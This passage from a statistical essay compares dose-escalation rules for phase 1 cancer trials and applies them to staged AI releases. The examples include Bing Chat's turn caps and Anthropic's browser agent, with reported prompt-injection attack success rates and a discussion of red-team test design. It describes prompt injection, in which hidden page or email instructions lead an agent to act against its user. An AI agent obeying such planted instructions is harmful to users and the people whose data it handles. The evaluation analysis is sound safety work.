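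When γ was 5/2 and more of the doses were too toxic, requiring more evidence to move up caused little or no loss of accuracy in finding the MTD. With six doses and φ = 0.25, the GLR rule found the MTD in 51.8% of trials with either value of k2, compared with 51.3% for BOIN. Both versions over-treated fewer patients than BOIN in all 27 scenarios.

A design's performance can't be predicted from its cut-points alone. At a target of 0.3, mTPI and the i3+3 still require more evidence to move down than BOIN does, but with six doses and γ = 2 all three over-treated about 32% of patients, while the GLR rule over-treated about 25%. Small cohorts produce few possible GLR values, so different cut-points can lead to the same decisions. BOIN and the i3+3, for instance, make identical moves at this target after three or six patients, and it hardly mattered whether the GLR rule's k2 was 1.05 or 1.1. Anyone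 choosing cut-points should therefore check which possible results they separate.

Zhang's measures also capture only part of the downside of caution, because they include the share of patients treated above the MTD but not the share treated below it. It is therefore unclear how many of the patients spared an excessive dose received the MTD and how many received too little. The measures also count every dose above the MTD equally, even though a true toxicity rate of 0.26 is much less worrying than one of 0.50.

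The simulations also relied on two assumptions that favour an easy move down. The true DLT rate never fell from one dose to the next, and every patient's outcome was known before the next decision (late toxicity would break this assumption). If a lower dose were more harmful, a low k2 would send patients to it sooner. Comparisons by supporters of other designs usually don't test this case either, because they also assume that toxicity rises with dose. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, for example, tests seven designs on 15 sets of true rates, all of which rise with dose.

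### Dropping a dose for good

After an ordinary move down, the trial can return to the higher dose later. All the designs in Zhang's simulations also used BOIN's safety rule, which permanently removes a dose and every higher one once the probability that the dose's true DLT rate is above φ exceeds 95%.

To calculate this probability, investigators start by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After x DLTs in n patients, the probability that the true rate exceeds φ is then equal to the chance of getting x or fewer heads in n + 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability φ. For two DLTs in three patients at φ = 0.25, this is

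1 − 4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 − 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.949

The trial moves down, but the dose narrowly avoids elimination. At a target of 0.2, the same result gives 0.973 and eliminates the dose. At a target of φ = 0.25, elimination requires three DLTs in three patients, four in six, five in nine or six in 12.

Zhang's alternative cut-off, a GLR of 1/3.87, made little difference to the simulated trials. For groups of three, six, nine and 12 patients at φ = 0.25, both cut-offs eliminate a dose after the same results.

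Eliminating a dose needs much stronger evidence than moving down from it because a mistaken elimination is harder to correct. Elimination also rules out higher doses that may never have been tried, which makes sense only if toxicity rises with dose. Oron and Flournoy (2024), in *Up-and-Down*, argue that many elimination rules are too aggressive because they ignore a bias in the observed rates. A trial tends to leave a dose after a bad result, so an unlucky first cohort can make the dose look worse than it is, with no later patients at that dose to correct the observed rate.

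Investigators often supplement the ban on skipping doses with a rule called coherence, which forbids moving to a higher dose immediately after a cohort with too many DLTs. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) still uses both rules, along with dose elimination.

*Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) describes a trial that skipped doses. None of the first six patients, all treated at the third dose level, had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), and the investigators jumped to the sixth level. Three of the four patients there had DLTs, as did five of six at the fourth level and three of six back at the third. In all, half of the 22 patients had a DLT.

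A high k1 can prevent some of the escalations that the coherence rule forbids. Suppose none of three patients has a DLT at one dose, the trial moves up, and a bad result sends it back down. One of the next three patients then has a DLT, so the total at the lower dose is one in six. With φ = 0.25, BOIN's boundaries would move the next cohort up again, straight after a DLT, but a trial with k1 = 1.5 would stay at the lower dose.

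### Using results from other doses

In a second set of simulations, Zhang tested whether data from other doses would improve the single-dose GLR's decisions. One version, the joint GLR, assumes only that DLT rates never fall as the dose rises. Two others assume a specific curve. The power model starts with a guess for the rate at each dose and raises all the guesses to the same power, so it has only one number to estimate from the results. The logistic model fits an S-shaped curve and has two numbers to estimate.

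Zhang set k1 to 1.5 and k2 to 1.05 throughout, and generated the true rates in three ways. The table covers the trials with six doses and φ = 0.25. It shows the percentage of trials that found the MTD, followed by the percentage of patients treated at doses above it.

| Source of the true rates | Current dose only | Rising rates | Power model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power model | 66.9 / 24.8 | 67.9 / 24.6 | 72.0 / 29.0 | 66.8 / 26.5 |
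| Logistic model | 39.0 / 26.9 | 39.6 / 27.0 | 43.5 / 30.0 | 43.2 / 27.7 |
| Neither | 42.3 / 22.4 | 43.5 / 22.9 | 38.4 / 32.0 | 41.5 / 24.6 |

A correct model improved the trials' accuracy by about five percentage points for the power model and four for the logistic. When neither model was correct, the power model found the MTD less often than the simple rule and treated nearly 50% more patients at doses above the MTD. The power model did well on the logistic curves even though it didn't match their shape. Zhang suggests that the mismatch was too small to outweigh the advantage of having only one number to estimate.

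The joint GLR made almost no difference, which Zhang attributes to its assumption being too weak for us to infer much about one dose from results at another. Ji and Yang point out that interval designs also make some indirect use of results at other doses, because a trial normally reaches a dose only after the one below has looked acceptable.

A badly fitting model can recommend a dose that few doctors would accept. Oron and Hoff describe a trial that used a power model with 15 dose levels. After 16 patients without a DLT, the investigators skipped from the fourth dose to the seventh, where the next two patients both had DLTs. The model still recommended moving up to the ninth dose. The investigators paused the trial and replaced the model. Two DLTs in two patients give a GLR of 1/16 at φ = 0.25, so under Zhang's rule the trial would have moved down.

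*Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model-Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (2025) proposes a compromise in which investigators keep BOIN's simple rule during the trial and fit a dose-response model only at the end, to choose the MTD. An error in the model can then affect the final recommendation but not the doses patients receive during the trial.

### The case for other designs

Some statisticians doubt that the choice between interval designs matters much. Duan, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Decision Framework for Phase I Dose-Finding Designs*, show that BOIN, mTPI and mTPI-2 all solve the same decision problem. Each design assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong move and 0 to a right one, and picks the move with the lowest expected loss. The designs differ mainly in the prior probabilities they assign to different DLT rates.

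Duan and colleagues tested designs on 1,000 random sets of true rates, with a target of 0.3 and up to 30 patients, and all performed almost identically. The designs selected the MTD in 60% to 62% of trials and gave 11% or 12% of patients doses above it. This is compatible with Zhang's results, in which the existing designs also over-treated about equally at a target of 0.3. Duan and colleagues did not test a rule with k1 well above k2, the kind of rule for which Zhang found the improvement.

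Duan and colleagues' framework could require more evidence for moving up than for moving down by assigning a larger loss to a mistaken move up. They mention this option but warn that it usually makes the decision rules more complex and harder to interpret. Zhang's rule avoids much of that difficulty because investigators can still print it as a table. But neither approach is a full solution, because both choose the next move without considering what a dose given now could teach investigators for later decisions. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own framework.

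That value is one argument against too much caution. Ji and Yang ran 2,000 simulated trials on each of 2,447 scenarios that users of an online trial-planning tool had entered. The 3+3 identified the MTD least accurately, and the other designs were about equally accurate. Ji and Yang note that greater safety usually means less accuracy, because investigators have to treat some patients above the MTD to learn that those doses are too toxic.

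Oron and Flournoy raise a more basic objection to nearly all modern designs. They argue that designs that keep estimating the best dose, including BOIN, tend to settle on one early. If this "early bet" is wrong, a small trial may end before new results can correct it. They defend the older up-and-down designs, which use only the most recent results. One version moves up if a cohort of three has no DLTs, repeats the dose if it has one, and moves down if it has two or three.

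Zhang's rule also counts every earlier patient at the current dose, so the objection applies to it too. Suppose two of the first three patients at a good dose have DLTs by chance. With φ = 0.25 and k1 = 1.5, Zhang's rule would require 12 more patients at that dose without a DLT before moving up. BOIN would require nine, and the up-and-down rule three. Requiring more evidence to move up therefore means a trial needs more patients to recover from early bad luck.

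Oron and Flournoy tested the designs on 500 random toxicity curves, in trials with eight doses, 30 patients and a target DLT rate of 0.3. With cohorts of three, the up-and-down rule was the best at choosing a dose with a true DLT rate between 0.2 and 0.4, and on average fewer than 25% of its patients had DLTs. But in one setting, where trials started halfway up the ladder, its average DLT rate was 32.7%, the highest of any design.

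This is partly because this up-and-down rule is equally likely to move up or down at a true DLT rate of about 0.35, so it tends to stay around doses slightly above the target. It also doesn't take earlier DLTs into account, so it can return to a dose that has already harmed several patients. Oron and Flournoy call this a valid concern and suggest adding an elimination rule, which would reduce accuracy somewhat. BOIN already had such a rule in their comparison, which may have put BOIN at a disadvantage.

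Averages can also hide how much individual trials vary. Oron and Hoff found that designs with a long memory matched up-and-down designs at finding the MTD, but the number of cohorts they treated at the MTD varied greatly between simulated trials. Even the order in which the same patients entered could change the outcome considerably. Zhang reports only averages, so it isn't clear how often a cautious GLR trial gets stuck at a poor dose.

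Other critics reject the goal that all these designs share, which is to find the highest tolerable dose. Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Current issues in dose-finding designs*, write that conventional phase 1 designs "cannot reliably identify safe and effective doses". For many newer cancer drugs, a higher dose brings more toxicity without more benefit, so that dose may not be the best one. Zhou, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Dose Finding and Related Topics in Drug Development*, write that the US Food and Drug Administration's Project Optimus is moving cancer trials towards weighing benefit against harm. Zhang regards the toxicity rule as a first step towards a design that weighs both.

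## What would count as a dose, a patient and a toxic event for an AI system?

Before a phase 1 trial starts, the investigators fix the doses, the outcomes that count as a DLT and the target rate. They don't have to define a patient. A developer who wants to use Zhang's rule for an AI release has to define all four, and each definition proposed here lacks something the clinical version has.

### The dose

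At least six features of a release could serve as the dose.

| Candidate dose | Example of a step up | How it differs from a drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | From 1,000 users to 10,000 | Exposes more people without necessarily raising the risk to each |
| Vetting of users | From trusted testers to anyone who pays | Changes who takes part, like a trial's entry criteria |
| Strength of safeguards | From human approval of every action to automatic checks | Safeguards differ in kind as well as amount |
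| Tools and autonomy | From reading web pages to filling in forms unasked | Has steps but no unit |
| Session length | From five exchanges to ten | Caps the dose, and most users take less |
| Release of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | From hosted access to a free download | A single jump, and the developer can't recall the copies |

Companies usually announce a wider release as a number of users, which is closer to the number of patients in a trial than to the dose. Suppose 2% of an agent's first 1,000 users suffer a harm event. If the next 9,000 are similar people using the same product, the rate stays at 2% while the number harmed rises from 20 to 200. Zhang's rule compares only the rate with φ, so a developer who also wants to limit total harm needs a separate cap, like the one in Li and colleagues' algorithm for phased release. In practice, a larger group will probably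 include less careful people and attract more attackers, so the rate may rise too.

Autonomy is more like the strength of a drug. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of autonomy for medical AI. The system only flags problems at the first level, suggests responses for a person to review at the second, and acts by itself within narrow limits at the third. It reaches the third level only after "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior", a condition that a value of k1 would make exact.

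Session length is the easiest of the six to measure, and Microsoft capped it in 2023 for Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine. The company launched a preview in early February with no limit on conversations, and some users got strange or rude replies. Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repeat itself or stray from its intended tone (TechSpot, *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*). On 17 February it announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply (Microsoft, *The new Bing & Edge*). It then raised the cap in steps, and Windows Central reported the last of them in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

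| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, early February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The table leaves out two smaller steps: a daily cap of 100 from 24 February and a session cap of eight before the cap of ten.

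These caps have a clear order because every ten-turn session begins with a five-turn session. If the chatbot and its users behave as before, raising the cap can't lower the chance that a session includes a bad reply. Microsoft changed the size of the audience separately, keeping a waiting list until May, when it opened the preview to everyone (Microsoft, 2023).

But a cap only limits the dose, whereas every patient assigned to 200 mg in a cancer trial is meant to take 200 mg. Microsoft reported that the vast majority of Bing users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Most sessions under a 30-turn cap would therefore end before turn 20 and provide no evidence about later turns. To test the higher cap, a developer would have to count the sessions that ran past turn 20.

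Microsoft published little evidence for the increases. When it raised the cap from eight turns to ten, an executive cited "steady progress with quality of experience" without giving specifics, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*. The company was also changing the model at the time. By late March the cap was above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first seen problems, and outsiders couldn't check whether the improvements justified that.

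Anthropic's release of a browser agent is a more recent and more complicated ladder. The agent is a Chrome extension that lets the company's AI model, Claude, click, type and navigate for the user. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to make the agent act against the user's wishes. The dates up to December 2025 come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. Max is one of Anthropic's paid plans. The last column gives the share of test attacks that succeeded with safeguards on.

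| Date | Who had access | Other changes at the same step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release | 11.2% |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue in the background | Not given |
| 29 September | Rest of the Max waiting list | New default model, work across several tabs | Not given |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, approved plans carried out without further permission | 1.4% with the newest model |
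| 18 December | All paid plans | Control from the desktop app, recorded workflows | Not given |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, no longer a beta | Automatic approval of actions that a classifier judges safe | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

The test behind the first figure, described in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the safeguards and 11.2% with them. For the November figure, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, and made about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts on each configuration. The last figures are from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which used a newer set of attacks.

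On 24 November, Anthropic admitted more users, gave the agent more freedom and offered a new model. If harm events had then become more common, Anthropic couldn't have told from a count of them which change was responsible. A developer can still treat each combination of users, tools and safeguards as one access level and go back to the previous combination after bad results, although some combinations have no obvious order because one feature tightens while another loosens. Trial investigators add up results across cohorts at the same dose because every cohort receives the same drug. After changing the model, an AI developer should restart the count or explain why the old results still apply.

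### The patient

A trial patient provides one outcome after a fixed period, but an AI user may start hundreds of sessions over many months, so the developer has to choose what to count.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people use a browser agent every week for four weeks. They start 20,000 sessions in total, which contain 500 hidden attacks. Forty of the attacks succeed, each in a different session. The successful attacks affect ten people and fall in 16 account-weeks, where an account-week is one account's use over one week.

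| Unit | Units with a harm event | All units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 40 | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| Account-week | 16 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| User | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Attack met | 40 | 500 | 8% |

If φ is 0.5% and the developer treats the units as independent, the GLR is in the billions for sessions, 1.54 for account-weeks and 1/7 for users. With k1 = 1.5 and k2 = 1.1, and the same 40 incidents, the developer would widen access if the unit is the session or the account-week, and narrow it if the unit is the user. Anyone who chooses the unit after seeing the results can therefore choose whether access is widened or narrowed.

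The closest match to a patient is probably the account-week, meaning one account observed for one week, because it has a fixed length. The rate of toxic events per user rises the longer the developer watches, and the rate per session depends on whether people do their work in one long session or ten short ones. But one person contributes many account-weeks, and a heavy user's week involves far more exposure than a light user's. The person harmed also may not be a user. If an agent forwards private emails to an attacker, it harms the people who wrote them, who never agreed to take part.

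The choice of unit also affects real test results. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5, a technical report on its abilities and risks, counts the same attacks by attempt and by scenario. A scenario is broken if at least one attempt on it succeeds. In the browser tests without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts on an older model, Opus 4.8, succeeded, but they broke 81 of 129 scenarios, or 63%. In coding tests, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but they broke 13 of 40 scenarios.

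The two counts can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Mythos 5, in the coding tests, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. Both changes may be due to chance, but a developer would record a small improvement if they counted attempts and a setback if they counted scenarios.

Figures from different companies are even harder to compare. VentureBeat (2026) set Anthropic's 31.5% beside OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's score measures resistance, so higher is better, and it covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. No industry standard exists for such tests, so two developers could both promise a target of 1% and mean different things by it.

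### The harm event and the target rate

Cancer doctors grade side effects on a standard scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), and a trial's protocol lists in advance which effects, at which grades, count as dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). An AI developer would need to publish a similar definition before the first test round, with severity grades and the name of whoever will judge disputed cases. For a browser agent, the definition might cover sending a message, deleting a file or making a purchase when the user did not ask for it.

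The grades matter because the GLR uses only a count of harm events. If two agents each have one harm event in 100 account-weeks, their GLR is the same even if one deleted a newsletter and the other emptied a bank account. Clinical trials have the same weakness, since a treatable grade 3 reaction and a death each count as one DLT. The range of severity may be much wider for an AI system, whose worst failure could affect many people at once. Zabolotnii and colleagues argue that medical AI errors with serious clinical consequences deserve extra checking.

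A developer could keep a separate count and target for each grade. The target might be 1% of account-weeks for events of grade 2 or above, and 0.01% for events of grade 4 or above. Access would widen only if the GLR reached k1 on every count, and narrow if it fell to 1/k2 on any of them. The developer could instead combine the grades in one score, for example by counting a serious event as 100 minor ones. That would require agreement on the weights, and Zhang's formula would no longer apply because the outcomes wouldn't be simply yes or no.

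After the August 2026 tests, Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and reported that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. Outsiders can more easily trust such a statement if the developer publishes the severity grades before the test, or if someone else assigns them.

Changing the judge can change the measured rate even if the agent stays the same. The AI model that graded Anthropic's November 2025 results was no longer available for the 2026 tests, so the company used a more capable grading system with manual review. The new system mistakes fewer failed attacks for successes, which may explain some of the difference between the two rounds. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that uses a sample of human judgements to correct an AI judge's results. The software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and it also requires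 at least 15 human labels when it makes this correction. A phase 1 trial may change the dose after three patients, but a doctor has examined each of them.

The target rate of toxic events can't come from oncology. A target as high as 30% can make sense there because doctors expect benefit and toxicity to rise together, but a browser agent can become more useful while failing less often.

The choice of target can reverse the decision. If the Chrome pilot's 11.2% means about 14 successful attacks in 123 independent tests, the GLR is about 1,300 at φ = 0.25, overwhelming evidence for widening access. At φ = 0.05 it is about 1/51, strong evidence against. Anthropic said it wanted rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release but didn't give a number. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". In November, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success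 rate was a meaningful risk, and opened the extension to all Max subscribers with a rate of 1.4%. Publishing φ beforehand would have let people argue about the target before they knew the results, though it wouldn't have settled this disagreement.

### Why a thousand tests are not a thousand patients

Zhang's formula assumes that outcomes are independent. That is usually reasonable for patients in a drug trial, but much less so for tests of an AI system, because a tester who finds a trick that works will use it again, and answers to several questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together.

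The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures how much information this costs. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives the formula as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of attempts per tester and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same tester. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who ran the test. If ρ is 1, all of a tester's attempts have the same outcome, so only the first provides any information.

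Suppose 20 testers make 50 attempts each, for a total of 1,000, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9, so the 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 170 independent ones. Doubling the attempts to 2,000 would raise that figure only to about 183, and no number of attempts by the same 20 testers could raise it above 200. If 200 testers made five attempts each, the original 1,000 would be equivalent to about 714 independent ones.

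This can change a decision. If 20 of the 1,000 attempts cause a harm event and φ is 3%, the ordinary formula gives a GLR of 7.0. A rough correction divides the logarithm of the GLR by the design effect, which reduces the GLR to 1.39. With k1 = 1.5, the developer would widen access at a GLR of 7.0 but keep it unchanged at 1.39.

Correlations in real tests can be much higher than 0.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, with and without a correction for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected error was about three times as large, which is equivalent to losing roughly eight-ninths of the questions.

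Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar limit. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which gives a ρ of 1/3. Each question then counts as at most three independent ones, however often the model answers it. If the same ρ applied to the 29 scenarios in Anthropic's Chrome pilot, the 123 tests would count as about 59 independent tests, and the GLR would weaken from 1/51 to about 1/7.

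Attack results also cluster strongly. Anthropic tested computer use, in which the model operates a screen directly, with 200 attack attempts on each of 14 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, all in the same scenario. The security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack on an earlier model, Opus 4.5, worked 4.7% of the time, as The Decoder reported. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some targets are much harder to break than others.

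Miller's correction, known as clustered standard errors, estimates the effect of related tests directly from the results, but it needs many clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with 20 members, each counted as one cluster, is well below that minimum.

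Hierarchical models are an alternative for small tests. In the version used by *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), each question or task has its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution that the analyst estimates from the data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that a Bayesian model of this general kind handled small, clustered tests better than the standard corrections.

A single model of the clustering can still be too simple. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one such model agrees with Miller's method if every cluster is equally repetitive. If some clusters are more repetitive than others, Miller's method still estimates the right variance, while the model relies on an average. Repetition probably varies between testers on a red team, since one may keep repeating a trick while another tries something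 new each time.

A developer could use a hierarchical model in Zhang's rule by comparing the best-fitting average rate at or below φ with the best-fitting average rate above it. The decision would then depend on how the harm events were spread among testers as well as how many there were, so the developer would lose one of the rule's main attractions, that the whole rule can be printed as a small table.

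### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

An attack success rate does not measure a user's risk, even after a perfect correction for clustering. Red-teamers deliberately search for failures, so their success rate depends on their skill, the number of attempts they get and where they look.

Anthropic's system card calls its assumptions about attackers "deliberately permissive". Test attackers can refine their methods on the test scenarios and try many times, while real attackers usually can't see their target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. The browser tests use only environments where the agent is certain to see the attack, but a user's risk depends on how often the agent meets one in normal browsing. At the pilot's success rate of 11.2%, if attacks appeared in one session in 100, one would succeed about once in 900 sessions. If they appeared in one session in 10,000, one would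 succeed about once in 90,000. Attackers can change that frequency at any time, for instance if a wider release makes the agent a more attractive target.

The success rate also depends on the strength of the attacks. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's best safeguards had a rate of 1.4%. By August 2026, newer models had reached 0% on Anthropic's original test, so the company replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Against those attacks, Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards had a rate of 16.7%. The settings differed somewhat, but the stronger attacks probably explain much of the increase. A target rate for attack tests means little unless the set of attacks is fixed, but a fixed set becomes less informative as developers train their models to resist it.

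A developer would do better to apply Zhang's rule to a sample of ordinary use, counting each account-week as a patient, and to make the attack tests a separate condition for widening access. For example, it might require that no attack from a current, independently chosen set causes a severe harm event. The sample of ordinary use could still miss successful attacks, because users and monitoring systems may not notice them.

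## How much testing would the thresholds require for rare harms?

Target rates for serious AI harms should be much lower than the 20% to 30% used in cancer trials, perhaps one event in a thousand tests or one in a million. The number of tests needed rises in inverse proportion to the target rate. At a target of one in a thousand, a developer using Zhang's k1 of 1.5 could widen access after about 400 tests without a harm event. Meeting Royall's benchmark for strong evidence would take about 3,500 such tests, or about 3.5 million at a target of one in a million. These numbers assume that tests are independent, so the clustering described earlier would increase the number needed.

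### Tests without a harm event

If none of n tests produces a harm event, the observed rate is zero and the GLR formula reduces to

GLR = (1 − φ)⁻ⁿ

To reach a GLR of k, the developer therefore needs ln k ÷ −ln(1 − φ) clean tests, or about (ln k)/φ when φ is small.

| Target rate φ | Clean tests for a GLR of 1.5 | For 8 | For 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 1% | 41 | 207 | 345 |
| 0.1% | 406 | 2,079 | 3,465 |
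| 0.01% | 4,055 | 20,794 | 34,656 |
| One in a million | about 405,000 | about 2.1 million | about 3.5 million |

Lowering the target tenfold takes ten times as many tests, whereas raising the required GLR from 8 to 32 takes only two-thirds more. If each test is one account-week, a pilot with 10,000 accounts would need about four years to complete 2.1 million tests.

A system can also complete its tests without an event by luck. If its true rate is exactly φ, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − φ)ⁿ, or one divided by the GLR. At φ = 0.001, such a system has a 67% chance of completing 406 tests without an event, and a system with twice that rate has a 44% chance. If the developer requires a GLR of 8, the number of tests rises to 2,079 and those chances fall to 12.5% and 1.6%. But good systems will then often fail too. A system with a true rate of 0.0005, half the tolerable rate, has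 only a 35% chance of completing all 2,079 tests without an event.

### When a harm event occurs

The effect of one harm event depends on the number of tests around it. At φ = 0.001, one event in 100 tests gives

GLR = (0.001/0.01) × (0.999/0.99)⁹⁹ ≈ 1/4.08

which is evidence against a tolerable rate. One event in 5,000 tests gives

GLR = (0.0002/0.001) × (0.9998/0.999)⁴⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 10.9

which is moderate evidence in favour.

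With k1 = 1.5 and k2 = 1.1, a developer who finds one event narrows access if the total is 624 tests or fewer, leaves it unchanged from 625 to 2,188, and widens it at 2,189 or more. A system right at the limit produces one event per 1,000 tests on average, so one event in roughly that many tests can't show which side of the limit the system is on. If both cut-points were 8, the range for leaving access unchanged would run from 49 to 4,605 tests.

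The next table shows how far each event pushes back a decision to widen access at φ = 0.001.

| Harm events so far | Total tests for a GLR of 1.5 | For 8 | For 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406 | 2,079 | 3,465 |
| 1 | 2,189 | 4,606 | 6,305 |
| 2 | 3,557 | 6,407 | 8,313 |

The size of the test round determines whether results can fall in the undecided zone. Suppose k1 = 1.5 and k2 = 1.1. If the developer recalculates the GLR after every test, any event in the first 406 tests leads to narrowing, and 406 tests without an event lead to widening, so the first decision is never to hold. With rounds of 1,000 tests, the developer widens access after no events, holds it after one and narrows it after two or more.

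Early events count especially heavily against an access level. A single event in the first 106 tests meets Zhang's alternative cut-off for dropping a level permanently, a GLR of 1/3.87. A system at half the target rate has about a 5% chance of an event in those tests. A developer who checks after every test could therefore permanently drop a good access level because of one chance event.

### Checking the results repeatedly

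Frequent checks also give a bad system more chances to look good. Statisticians call strong evidence for the wrong hypothesis "misleading evidence". When the two hypotheses are single rates fixed before testing, there is a limit on how often misleading evidence can occur.

Take 0.0005 as the safe rate and 0.002 as the unsafe rate, half and double a target of 0.001. The likelihood ratio for safe over unsafe starts at 1. Each clean test multiplies it by 0.9995/0.998, or about 1.0015, and each harm event multiplies it by 0.0005/0.002, or 1/4. If the system is in fact unsafe, with a true rate of 0.002, the average multiplier is

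0.002 × 1/4 + 0.998 × (0.9995/0.998) = 0.0005 + 0.9995 = 1

The ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1, plays a fair game and can't go into debt. If the gambler had more than a 1/k chance of ever reaching k, planning to stop there would give them an expected total above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever seeing misleading evidence of strength k is therefore at most 1/k, even if the developer checks after every test and sets no limit on the number of tests. According to *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017), this bound goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1970.

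The GLR has no such guarantee because it picks the best-fitting rates after the results are in. In a cancer trial with φ = 0.25 and a true rate of exactly 0.25, its average value after three patients is about 1.45, whereas a fair bet would average 1. Blume and Choi (2017), in *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints*, note that if an investigator compares a true hypothesis with whichever alternative fits best at each look, and can look forever, the evidence is certain to pass any fixed k eventually. In an AI release, the GLR of a system with a true rate of exactly φ would likewise reach any k1 eventually if testing continued.

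Under Zhang's definition, a rate of exactly φ is still tolerable, so widening access to that system would not strictly be a mistake. But a system with a slightly higher rate would produce almost the same results over any practical number of tests. Zhang's rule would often narrow access before the GLR reached k1, but a developer keen to launch might ignore the signals to narrow and keep testing.

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) measured the difference in a simulation with a true rate of 0.5. Each run checked the evidence after every observation, up to 500, and rejected the true rate if a ratio against it reached 20. A likelihood ratio with a fixed alternative of 0.65 wrongly rejected the true rate in 4.2% of 10,000 runs, within the 5% limit. Using the best-fitting alternative instead raised this to 22.5%.

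Blume and Choi think the problem is manageable if investigators wait before first looking at the data. In one of their examples, investigators running a trial of 500 participants first look after 50 have enrolled, then again after each additional participant. The chance of wrongly seeing 20-to-1 evidence for some alternative is at most 5.6%. If looks begin after the first 1% of participants, the limit rises to 11.2%.

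This reassurance doesn't carry over well to rare harms, because Blume and Choi's figures come from the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when the expected number of events is about two. For a single look with k = 8, their formula gives a 2.1% chance of being misled. At φ = 0.001 and 2,079 tests, the actual chance is 12.5%, which is the probability of seeing no harms, the only result that reaches a GLR of 8. If the developer checks after every test up to 10,000 and stops only to widen access, the chance rises to about 17%.

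### Fixing both rates in advance

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. Before testing, the developer chooses two specific harm rates to compare and two boundaries for the likelihood ratio. The developer then updates the ratio after every test and stops when the ratio reaches either boundary.

With 0.0005 as safe, 0.002 as unsafe and boundaries of 32 and 1/32, the ratio after n tests with x harm events is

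LR = (1/4)ˣ × (0.9995/0.998)ⁿ⁻ˣ

If no events occur, the ratio reaches 32 after about 2,308 tests. Each event divides the ratio by four, and offsetting that takes about 923 more tests without an event. At the other boundary, the developer narrows access after three events in the first 464 tests or four in the first 1,388.

The table gives approximate results for this test at three true rates, if the developer checks after every test.

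| True harm rate | Chance of widening | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 4,100 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 6,600 |
| 0.002 | 3% | 2,900 |

The test therefore separates the two chosen rates well. A system whose rate is between them takes longest to test, and near the middle the decision depends partly on chance. A test built to catch a rate of 0.002 would give little reassurance to someone who objects to widening access at 0.0012.

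Rare harms make the test slow because each result carries little information. Polson and colleagues show that the average number of observations needed to reach a threshold b is roughly ln b divided by the average growth of the log-likelihood ratio per observation. In their example of monitoring a classifier, the growth is 0.05 and the threshold is 100, so reaching it takes about 92 observations on average. For an AI system with a true harm rate of 0.0005, the growth in the test above is only about 0.0008.

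### Betting against an unsafe rate

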